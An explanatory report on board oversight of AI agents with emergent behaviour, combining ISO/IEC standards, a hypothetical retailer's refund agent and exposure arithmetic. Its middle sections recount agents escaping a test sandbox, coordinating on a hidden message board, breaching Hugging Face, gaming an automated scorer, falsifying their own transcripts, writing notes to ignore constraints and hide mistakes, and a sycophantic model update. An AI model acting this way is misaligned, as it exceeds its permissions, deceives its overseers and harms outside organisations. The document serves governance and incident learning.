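# How boards evaluate, direct and monitor AI agents whose behaviour emerges after deployment

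## The evaluate-direct-monitor cycle and agents that act in unplanned ways

The evaluate-direct-monitor cycle is the standard account of how an organisation's leaders oversee its technology. They judge the technology it uses or plans to use (evaluate), decide what it is for and what limits apply (direct), and check results against that decision (monitor). They use what they learn from monitoring in the next evaluation, so the three tasks form a cycle.

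A governing body, usually called a board, consists of the directors of a company, the trustees of a charity or the elected members of a council. The board answers for the whole organisation, but management runs it within limits the board sets. Many boards meet only a few times a year and work from papers that managers write. This arrangement suits AI agents less well than it suits accounting software, which treats an invoice in March as it did in January. Some of an agent's behaviour appears only in use, after the designers and testers have finished.

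### From AS 8015 to ISO/IEC 38500

The simple evaluate-direct-monitor model comes from Australia. After the dot-com collapse and a run of expensive failures in corporate computing, Standards Australia, the country's non-governmental standards body, set up a committee with members from more than 30 organisations, including the bankers' association, the Institute of Company Directors and the defence department. In January 2005 it published AS 8015, a twelve-page standard that made an organisation's leaders responsible for information and communication technology. The standard set out six principles, on responsibility, planning, acquisition, performance, conformity with rules, and human factors. In its model, directors evaluate and direct the plans for using technology, then monitor whether the use achieves those plans. AS 8015 left out the management systems and processes that fill most documents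 of this kind.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) based ISO/IEC 38500 on the Australian text, issued it in 2008 and revised it in 2015. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Governance of IT for the organization* (2024), came out in February of that year. It adopts the eleven principles of ISO 37000, a general standard on governing organisations, and includes a framework from a separate technical report. It also adds a fourth task to the model, "engage stakeholders". Under this task, an organisation identifies and consults the people its technology affects, states its commitments on the use of technology and data, and tells those people promptly when it breaks a commitment. People still use the older three-part name. The fourth task matters in practice for an agent that talks to the public, since a customer may notice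 a fault before anyone inside the company does.

ISO/IEC 38500 is a voluntary standard that sets out principles without detail on implementation. It does not specify how many test cases a board should demand, what error rate to accept or who may switch a system off.

### What the tasks ask of a board

ISO/IEC defines "evaluate" as to "consider and make informed judgements". The board examines present and future uses of technology, including plans, proposals and supplier contracts, and weighs them against the organisation's aims and the pressures on it, such as new law or technical change. It should do so continually as circumstances change, not only when approving a purchase, and this continual evaluation matters a great deal with agents.

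To direct is to "communicate desired purposes and outcomes". The board assigns responsibility for strategies and policies and sees that managers carry them out. Strategies set out what the technology should achieve, and policies define acceptable behaviour in its use. For an agent, the result is a direction, a written decision on what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. The direction reflects the board's risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk that the organisation is willing to take. A tolerance expresses that appetite as a measurable limit, for one behaviour or one kind of loss, beyond which someone must act.

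To monitor is to review "as a basis for appropriate decisions and adjustments". This covers routine information about progress against plans, periodic reviews of overall results, and compliance with law, contracts and internal policy. Under this definition, a board that receives a report but could not change anything based on it has not monitored.

ISO/IEC also separates governance from management. Governance means setting the purpose and the limits and being accountable for them, while management means making choices within those limits to pursue the objectives. A board may delegate responsibility for particular aspects of technology to managers, but it remains accountable for the effective, efficient and acceptable use of the technology. Someone who holds both kinds of role, such as a chief executive with a seat on the board, should know which role they are deciding in. ISO/IEC JTC 1's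 *SC 40 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from the subcommittee responsible for 38500, lists confusion between governance and management as a specific challenge, which the subcommittee encounters across national boundaries and even among standards committees.

COBIT, the other framework that a board is likely to meet, uses the same three tasks. ISACA, a professional association, first released it in 1996 to help financial auditors work in computerised businesses, and later widened it to cover the management and governance of technology as a whole. COBIT sorts the work into five groups of processes. The board's group is "Evaluate, Direct and Monitor". The other four belong to management. Three of them cover planning, building and running services, and the fourth has the confusingly similar title "Monitor, Evaluate and Assess". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, ISACA contributes actively to the subcommittee's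 work on governance, which helps explain the likeness to 38500.

The word "monitor" also causes confusion when boards talk to engineers, who use it for software that reads an agent's activity and raises alerts. That software is better called an automated monitor. The board's monitoring is a task for people, which may rely on such software and includes asking whether the software works.

### What ISO/IEC 38507 adds about AI

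In April 2022, ISO/IEC's subcommittees for IT governance and artificial intelligence jointly published guidance for boards, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (ISO/IEC 38507). It covers organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it. It therefore applies to an AI laboratory's board and to internal deployment, where the laboratory's own staff or systems use a model before or without public release.

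ISO/IEC names three features that set AI apart from other technology for governance purposes, one of which is the ability to automate decisions. A machine-learning system typically produces a probability, such as a 97% chance that a part fails its quality requirements, and in many cases the system then acts on the result. ISO/IEC tells boards to treat as a major consideration the possibility that a system will go from presenting options to carrying one out with no person involved.

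Another feature is that these systems solve problems through data analysis and learning, whereas conventional software follows logic that people have written. An auditor who wants to know how an ordinary program treats late returns can read the rule in the code. A learned model may have no such rule, and the auditor then has to try cases and see what happens. The remaining feature is that an AI system can adapt as its environment changes, in ways that nobody has explicitly coded or necessarily knows in advance.

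ISO/IEC lists among the consequences a growing gap between the speed at which automated learning systems change and the speed of the human controls meant to keep them compliant. It gives no figures for this, and the recorded incidents are better evidence. Its point about delegation is easier to check against experience. A colleague will understand a manager who says to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays". An AI system may lack the context to carry out the same instruction correctly, such as which holidays and whose repayments are meant, and what happens to the interest. Controls designed for delegating work to people may therefore fail when a company delegates the same work to software.

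Under the 2022 ISO/IEC guidance, board members are accountable for decisions made throughout the organisation, including those made through AI, and should not hold the system itself responsible. They can face penalties, removal from office or legal action if a problem arises because of inadequate diligence or oversight. Management still chooses the particular AI system, under the board's guidance. ISO/IEC suggests that boards improve their own knowledge of AI, review its use more often, update the criteria by which they monitor it, and strengthen their risk, audit or ethics committees.

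ISO/IEC has not revised 38507 to match the 2024 edition of 38500. In June 2026 ISO still listed the 2022 text as a published standard, with no revision project. The OECD's register of AI policies recorded it as active and non-binding in July 2026, in the entry *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2026). The subcommittee for IT governance plans to align the whole 38500 series with the new edition "over the next few years", but ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives priority to other parts, which cover implementation, the governance model and framework, and data. In July, ISO (2026) listed a proposal for the part on the model and framework among its new work items.

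The mismatch in the text is small. The 2022 guidance refers readers to the three tasks in the 2015 edition, so a board that uses both documents has to add stakeholder engagement itself. The guidance's age is a larger problem, because the drafters finished before companies began using agents based on language models in any number. A revision would not fix this quickly. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, puts the usual time from proposal to published standard at 18 to 36 months in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and judges that too slow for agents. At that pace, a revision proposed in October 2026 would appear between April 2028 and October 2029.

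### Agents and emergent behaviour

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Tools are other software that the system can operate, such as a customer database, a payment service or an e-mail account. An agent handling a shop's refunds might look up the order, decide whether the customer qualifies, send the money and write to confirm. In doing so, it takes the step from option to execution that 38507 describes. A chatbot that only explains the refund rules is not an agent in this sense.

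Emergent behaviour is a pattern of action that nobody specified and that testing before release did not show. This excludes faults that testers found and measured, which are known defects, and single slips, which are not yet a pattern. Whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on the testing, so a company that tests more widely will meet fewer surprises with the same agent. Calling behaviour emergent implies nothing about the agent's intentions. ISO/IEC warns boards against ascribing thought or moral judgement to AI systems beyond what is needed to understand their role, and "the agent wanted to please the customer" is a poor basis for a decision about limits. Emergent behaviour may be useful, as when an agent finds a shorter route to settling a complaint, but the difficulty for the board is that nobody accountable has judged it.

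### The retailer's service agent

In a hypothetical example, a retailer puts an agent in charge of customer service, with access to orders, customer records and payments. The board is concerned about two behaviours. Behaviour A is paying refunds that company policy does not allow, for example on goods returned too late. Behaviour B is disclosing one customer's data to another.

| Feature of the example | Value |
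|---|---|
| Cases the agent handles | 50,000 a month |
| Refund it may pay without a person's approval | up to $200 |
| Behaviour A, normal rate | 0.5% of cases, or 250 a month |
| Behaviour A, average refund | $120 |
| Behaviour A, normal cost | $30,000 a month |
| Behaviour B | never seen in tests |

The $200 limit does little against behaviour A, since the average wrong refund is well below it. The board may still decide that $30,000 a month is an acceptable cost for quick service. A at its normal rate would then be a known defect within the company's risk appetite, and only a new pattern, such as the agent wrongly accepting a new kind of claim, would count as emergent. Behaviour B would be emergent the first time it recurred, and the board has no normal rate to compare it with. B is a realistic worry, as ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* warns that agents can expose sensitive data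 by misinterpreting what a user has permission to see.

Suppose the board handles this agent as it handles other software. It reads the proposal and the test results, approves the launch with the $200 limit and a rule that customer data stay private, and asks for quarterly reports. Formally, it has evaluated the agent, directed its use and arranged to monitor it.

### The assumption behind a single approval

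The approval rests on test results from before the launch, so it stays sound between reviews only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in those tests. This is a fair assumption for an accounting package, because the program changes when somebody installs a new version, which a careful company tests first. The assumption can fail in several ways with the agent.

The supplier may replace or adjust the underlying model while the retailer's own systems stay the same. The agent's surroundings may also change. Customers may share wording that tends to win refunds, or staff may connect the agent to the loyalty-card database so that it can answer questions about points. Even a model that stays fixed after training will act differently when it receives different requests and has different tools.

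High volume alone can reveal behaviour that tests missed, even if nothing changes after launch. Suppose the agent commits behaviour B in one case out of 20,000, and the retailer ran 1,000 test conversations before launch. The chance that the tests showed no disclosure is (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000, or about 95%. In use, the same agent would make an average of 2.5 disclosures a month, or seven or eight before the first quarterly report. The testers made no mistake, and the statement "never seen in tests" was true when the board read it.

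If the rate of Behaviour A doubles to 1% just after a board meeting, the agent pays 250 more wrong refunds a month. At $120 each, these cost $30,000 a month, or $90,000 by the time the next quarterly report is due. Each refund is within the $200 limit, so the limit alone does not trigger an alert.

Boards have long used policies and periodic reports to oversee employees, who also do things that nobody planned, but the agent works on a different scale. A clerk who handles 800 cases a month would need more than five years to get through the agent's monthly load, and a clerk with the same one-in-20,000 fault would make the error about once every two years. Clerks also differ from one another, so one clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's cases. Because the agent applies the same model to every case, a flaw in the model reaches every customer whose case triggers it.

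Boards should still evaluate, direct and monitor agents that act in unplanned ways. The 2024 ISO/IEC text already calls for continual evaluation and asks boards to see that unintended consequences of automated decisions are dealt with swiftly. It also says that existing measurement intervals may be too long where AI is involved. Boards got used to approving a system once and then reading quarterly reports when technology was slower and more predictable. Meeting more often would not solve the problem, because even if a board met every month, the agent would have handled 50,000 cases between meetings. The board has to decide in advance who watches the agent between meetings and what those people may do without asking.

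## Recorded cases and how long they took to notice

The fullest records of agents acting in unplanned ways come from AI laboratories, above all OpenAI, which published dated accounts of several incidents in 2026. Readers can use the dates to calculate the detection delay, the time from when a behaviour starts to when somebody responsible learns of it. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. The alert that led OpenAI to discover this came eleven days after the agents had reached the internet.

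Most of the incidents happened in training or testing, so a company that buys agents cannot estimate its own risk from these cases. They are more useful as evidence of where unplanned behaviour comes from and which warnings people overlook.

### Four sources of emergent behaviour

Some behaviour is so rare that only heavy use reveals it, as with the retailer's agent that discloses customer data once in 20,000 cases. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter, so tests are only proxies. It adds on its alignment blog that some failures arise only once models meet the full range of real-world use. Public accounts seldom give a rate for such behaviour, and the nearest example is the July 2026 test, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’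 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that a single agent started the main message board that about 1,200 of them came to use without permission. A trial with a hundred agents might well not have revealed this behaviour.

New tools or surroundings can also bring out behaviour that nobody planned. In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI describes a training run on May 8 in which it unintentionally asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that the agent had no internet access to fetch. The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attacked the internal service that supplied its software packages, without success. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* includes a milder case, in which a user asked a model for the source of an answer about lake sizes. The model had found the answer with a program, so it uploaded the file to have something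 to cite, and did not tell the user.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of the test, but should have reassessed whether to continue the task with each new capability or tool. For the retailer, connecting the agent to the loyalty-card database would call for such a reassessment.

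Behaviour can also emerge from interaction with users or other agents. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note requesting it on the shared software service. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information exchanged this way. Testing one agent alone could not have shown this.

Finally, the model or its memory may change. The agents that set up the July message board had gone through training while the earlier board was in use, and they found another way to communicate after OpenAI closed off the first. This suggests that training had carried the habit over. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

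An agent's memory can change while its model stays the same, because agents on long tasks write summaries for themselves and work from them later. OpenAI found an unreleased model inserting instructions into its summaries that told it to ignore its normal constraints. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* reports at least 27 affected notes. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from users. A company that checks only the model version would miss such changes. OpenAI warns that these are individual instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

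### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

All four sources contributed to the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

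People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July. Around May 26, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network traffic. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run.

The service then failed under the volume of agent activity late on July 4. After another alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, restricted what agents could request from it, and let cyber tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

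The detection delay depends on whose knowledge counts. Measured from the first note on May 12, it was about 14 days if the internal team counts as "somebody responsible", and at least 55 days if only the leaders do, because they still did not understand the situation on July 6. A board that sets a detection target has to name the person who must know, or managers can meet the target while nobody with the power to stop the agent knows about the problem.

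### The breach and its discovery

Agents in the new tests reached the internet on July 8. On July 11 they entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single compromised server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's daily logs add up to 17,613 actions. The company cut off access on July 13.

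By then the attack was already winding down. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, but could not establish why.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were involved. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems, which agents in further test runs were attacking. On July 20, responders investigating that attack found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI attributed the breach to its agents on July 20 and disclosed this on July 21.

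OpenAI found the breach through an alert about a different attack, on its own systems. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the company might have taken much longer to connect them with Hugging Face.

Containment took at least nine days. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on July 29 they found another version still running with little traffic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the intrusion had reached part of the company's detection system.

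### The METR investigation

The most independent evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between July 8 and July 13, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but as the investigators understood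 it, OpenAI had never built that check. Agents joined the attack even when they noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

The agents also divided up the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and others risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Together they reached results that none could have reached alone. Limits written for individual agents would be poorly suited to this kind of coordination.

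The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. An organisation that relies on an agent's log to know what the agent did should therefore check it against records the agent cannot alter.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no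 payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not establish why OpenAI's staff missed the earlier signs.

### Cases in other settings

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, on June 18. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the government on September 10. Detection took between 44 and 74 days, depending on the day in August, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. These delays need different remedies, even though a customer or regulator experiences them as one. Better monitoring shortens the first, while the second depends on who has the authority to tell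 outsiders.

Tests at laboratories other than OpenAI have also reached real organisations. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

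OpenAI has also described problems with an internally deployed research model built to work autonomously for long periods. The model caused enough trouble among staff users that the company took it offline to add safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi interprets the behaviour as the model getting around instructions and restrictions to complete tasks. He credits OpenAI with withdrawing a useful model and publishing a candid account, but doubts that catching such attempts one by one will work for long as models improve.

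The clearest case from public use began on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Standard tests and a small trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

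By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot at the time and had little ability to act as an agent, but the case fits the definition of emergent behaviour better than the laboratory incidents do, because the pattern became clear only after release.

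### Start, discovery and containment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment by employees, and external deployment to the public. The table divides research into training and testing because a model is still changing during training. A case in either stage is not strictly post-deployment, even when the agents reach someone else's live systems. A blank cell means there is no confirmed detail.

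| Case | Stage | Start | Discovery | Discovered by | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Public use | April 24–25, 2025 | By April 27 | Users and OpenAI staff | Return to previous version from April 28 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Testing | From April 2026 | | | |
| First OpenAI message board | Training | May 12, 2026 | About May 26 | Internal OpenAI team | |
| Medicare portal access | | June 18, 2026 | August | | |
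| Takeover of OpenAI's software service | Testing | June 26, 2026 | Alert June 27; takeover found July 5 | OpenAI's security tools and responders | Service offline July 5 |
| Hugging Face breach | Testing | Internet July 8, 2026; breach July 11 | By July 13 at Hugging Face; July 20 at OpenAI | Each company separately | Access cut July 13; OpenAI's measures from July 20 |
| OpenAI's autonomous research model | Internal deployment | | | OpenAI | Model taken offline |
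| Escape from a closed training environment | Training | September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's automated monitors | Training paused |

One of the shorter delays was in public use, probably because millions of people could see the fault and many complained. A retailer could hope for similar help from customers if its agent were rude, but much less with behaviour A, because customers have little reason to report a refund they were not entitled to.

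### OpenAI's replay and the September escape

OpenAI has since argued, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026), that it would now notice much sooner. The post covers tests of its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

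A replay of this kind can show that the current monitors detect signs in the recorded activity, and roughly how soon. This is useful because the July failure was partly a gap in monitoring coverage. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the tests where the incident began, and that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

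The result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next incident. OpenAI's engineers knew what had happened in July when they expanded the system, and a monitor may do well on a case its builders have studied but miss an unfamiliar one. The alert time is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged every agent would have caught the July escape within minutes but been useless. A test on recorded activity also cannot show how agents would react to being monitored. The July agents put considerable effort into altering their own transcripts, and they might have acted differently if they had found signs of the new monitors.

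A replay also can't test what people would have done with the warning. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that responders could have interrupted the activity "well before our models were able to access external services". This is plausible for the breach of July 11 but doubtful for outside services in general, because OpenAI says agents were on a public website on July 8. Dubach reports that, in Hugging Face's records, only 93 minutes passed between the first recovered action on July 9 and a command run with full control on an outside system. Responders would have had to act at once, but on June 27 they had traced a real alert to the right test and let the test continue.

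The September escape is better evidence because it happened live. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. But this is a single case, reported by the company whose monitoring it makes look good, and the report would not include escapes that the monitors missed. It also happened two months after a public breach, when responders had every reason to take an alert seriously.

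At 50,000 cases a month, the retailer's agent handles about 21 cases in 18 minutes and about 18,000 in 11 days. If a new fault added wrong refunds in 0.5% of cases, at the usual $120 each, taking 11 days to notice it would cost about $11,000, whereas 18 minutes would probably pass without a wrong refund. However, a monitor would need several wrong refunds to tell a new pattern from the normal error rate, and even ten would take about 29 hours to occur.

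## Who acts at each level, and how fast

Between two quarterly meetings, the retailer's agent handles about 150,000 cases that the board never sees. The board can still evaluate, direct and monitor the agent if it divides the work among people and systems that operate at different speeds. Automatic controls act in seconds or minutes, on-call staff in hours, a management committee in days or weeks, and a board committee monthly or quarterly. The full board considers the agent once a year and whenever somebody escalates a problem.

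Each level repeats the three tasks on its own scale. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) take this arrangement from the management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that every working unit should contain the whole regulatory structure in miniature. In their version, each team runs the full oversight loop for the agents it owns, within limits the enterprise sets. They argue that people cannot oversee agents unaided, because the range of agents' behaviour grows with their number and tools while human capacity stays the same. Sorting, summarising and escalation have to multiply that capacity until it matches the range of behaviour at its peak. That range is hard to measure, but alert counts give a rough test. If the retailer's staff can examine 40 alerts a day and a bad day produces 200, software has to merge or dismiss four in every five.

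### What each level does

| Level | Evaluates | Directs | Monitors | Passes up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic controls (seconds to minutes) | Each action against preset limits | Allow, hold or block the action | Counts of refunds, errors and blocked actions | Up: alerts and records |
| On-call staff (hours) | Whether an alert is a real fault, and how far it extends | Suspend the agent or one function | Repeat alerts and recovery | Up: incidents beyond their authority. Down: temporary limits |
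| Management committee (days to weeks) | Patterns across incidents; proposed changes to model or tools | Working limits, repairs and staffing | Error rates, losses and response times | Up: actual and forecast breaches of tolerance. Down: revised working limits |
| Board committee (monthly or quarterly) | Whether tolerances still suit the risk | Changes that the board has empowered it to make | Results against tolerance; whether others acted in time | Up: matters for the full board. Down: new tolerances |
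| Full board (annually and on escalation) | Whether to use the agent for this purpose at all | Risk appetite, direction and who holds authority | The year's results and the committee's work | Down: the direction |

All five levels depend on the company knowing that the agent exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) claims that most organisations now have unapproved agents in use, often without their directors' knowledge. The management committee therefore needs a list of agents before it can do much else.

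Software at the fastest level only applies judgements that people made earlier, as it already does in securities trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately and to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. It also calls for different controls before an order, during trading and afterwards.

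The retailer can copy this division with a check before each refund, alerts during the day and a review of completed cases. Cancellation is harder to copy because the retailer can stop a refund that is still in a queue, like an unexecuted order, but cannot recall an e-mail that has disclosed a customer's address. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, so a company should run drills to time its own.

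On-call staff have to be able to stop the agent at any hour. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Australian boards, advises that stopping an agent should need no specialised technical knowledge, and that companies should test the ability to stop it like any other business continuity measure.

These staff also need protection from being sent too many tickets. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of agents in which one mistakes a harmless login anomaly for stolen credentials and records this in shared memory. Other agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices, and people receive thousands of plausible tickets that all stem from one mistake. They propose that software resolve routine problems, an AI system investigate the next tier, and people make the remaining decisions. Each handover would have an agreed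 time, which adds to the total delay.

News can also lose urgency as it moves up the levels. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that the most severe alerts go straight to the accountable executive. Such a route could have helped OpenAI's leaders in June 2026, when responders knew about the agents' message board but the leaders did not. The retailer might report the first confirmed disclosure of customer data to the on-call team, the responsible executive and the chair of the board committee at the same time.

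Limits can also tighten without a meeting. The same framework uses an "error budget", an idea from engineers who run large computer systems. The budget equals the number of decisions multiplied by the share that may go wrong. If the retailer accepts wrong refunds in 0.5% of 50,000 monthly cases, its budget is 250 wrong refunds a month. The agent sends more cases to people as the budget runs down. At an error rate of 2%, the agent would make about 33 wrong refunds a day and use up the month's budget in seven and a half days.

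Most of the evidence for the framework describes the problem it is meant to address. Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of documented production failures crossed more than one of their four layers of oversight, but that figure does not measure whether error budgets or tiers reduce losses.

### Exposure and the three delays

To choose the speeds, a board can estimate how much harm a fault would do before somebody stopped it:

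**exposure = harm per day × (detection delay + decision delay + action delay)**

The decision delay is the time from when somebody responsible knows of the fault until somebody with authority chooses a response. The action delay is the time the response then takes to work.

Suppose behaviour A, the wrong refunds, rises from 0.5% of cases to 2%. The agent now pays 1,000 wrong refunds a month instead of 250. At $120 each, the extra 750 cost $90,000 a month, or $3,000 a day.

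| Discovery after | Possible route | Extra cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Quarterly report | $270,000 |
| 14 days | Fortnightly management review | $42,000 |
| 1 day | Daily check or automated alert | $3,000 |

If the board will tolerate a loss of $50,000, at $3,000 a day the company has just under 17 days to detect the fault, decide what to do and act. If detection takes 14 days, less than three days remain to decide and act. The decision cannot wait for a quarterly meeting even if detection is instant, because a fault that starts at a random point between meetings would continue for an average of 45 days before the next one, at an average cost of $135,000.

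Fast detection achieves little if the decision is slow. If an automated monitor finds the fault in one day but only a monthly committee may suspend refunds, the retailer could wait 31 days and lose $93,000. If a weekly review takes seven days to find the same fault but on-call staff decide and act within five hours, the loss is about $22,000. Action can also be slow. OpenAI needed at least nine days to contain its agents in July 2026, and a nine-day delay would cost the retailer $27,000.

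The board does not know in advance how bad a fault will be, so it should repeat the calculation for several cases.

| Fault | Extra loss per day | Time to reach $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A rises to 1% | $1,000 | 50 days |
| Behaviour A rises to 2% | $3,000 | 16.7 days |
| Behaviour A rises to 5% | $9,000 | 5.6 days |
| Agent wrongly pays $200 in every case | about $332,000 | 3.6 hours |

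A monthly committee could handle the mildest fault if it were told promptly. On-call staff might be too late for the most extreme fault, which calls for an automatic cap on total refunds. Likely faults are therefore a reasonable basis for timing human reviews, but the automatic limits should reflect the worst the agent's permissions allow.

The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a constant rate. If the loss starts at $3,000 a day and doubles daily, the total passes $50,000 on the fifth day. Losses can grow this way when agents share memory or act on one another's output. Telukunta and colleagues advise companies to estimate the average number of further failures each failure causes and keep it below one, even under the heaviest load. Above one, errors can keep multiplying. At 0.5, each original error leads to an average of two errors in total, including itself.

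If the board will not tolerate any disclosure of customer data (behaviour B), the retailer has to prevent it, for example by letting the agent open only the current customer's record. Even fast detection comes after the first disclosure, though it would still limit repetition.

The formula leaves out the disruption caused by intervening. If the agent were suspended, the retailer would need about 63 clerks, each handling 800 cases a month, to take over its work. On-call staff should therefore be able to take a smaller step, such as holding refunds for approval while the agent keeps answering questions.

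### Measurement intervals in ISO/IEC 38500

In clause 7.2.6 of the 2024 standard, ISO/IEC warns about overlong measurement intervals because agile development changes systems rapidly, and automation, security threats and AI "can alter outcomes very quickly". In such cases, organisations should consider proactive or predictive alerts in addition to monitoring. They should also monitor some systems against both governance and management limits, and alert a person when a system might be about to exceed one.

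Suppose the retailer's managers aim to keep wrong refunds below 1% of cases. This target is a management limit, which they may change themselves. The $50,000 tolerance is a governance limit because it belongs to the board. With an alert tied only to the 1% target, managers would learn that service was poor, but nobody would learn that the company was heading for a loss the board had ruled out.

A predictive alert uses the trend. After four days at $3,000 a day, the loss is $12,000, and a simple projection has it reaching the $50,000 limit on day 17. An alert on day four leaves more than 12 days to respond, whereas an alert at the limit leaves none.

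The ISO/IEC clause gives no intervals or thresholds, so the board has to set them, for example by using the exposure calculation. To help connect the levels, other clauses recommend giving authority to the people best placed to exercise it and telling the board promptly about material breaches. The standard also describes policies that configure systems directly, so managers could turn the board's written limit into a setting in the refund software.

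### Oversight that waits for an event

Many organisations may start from a different arrangement. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They recruited the officials through a certificate course on AI that Schmitz coordinated and analysed the interviews for common themes.

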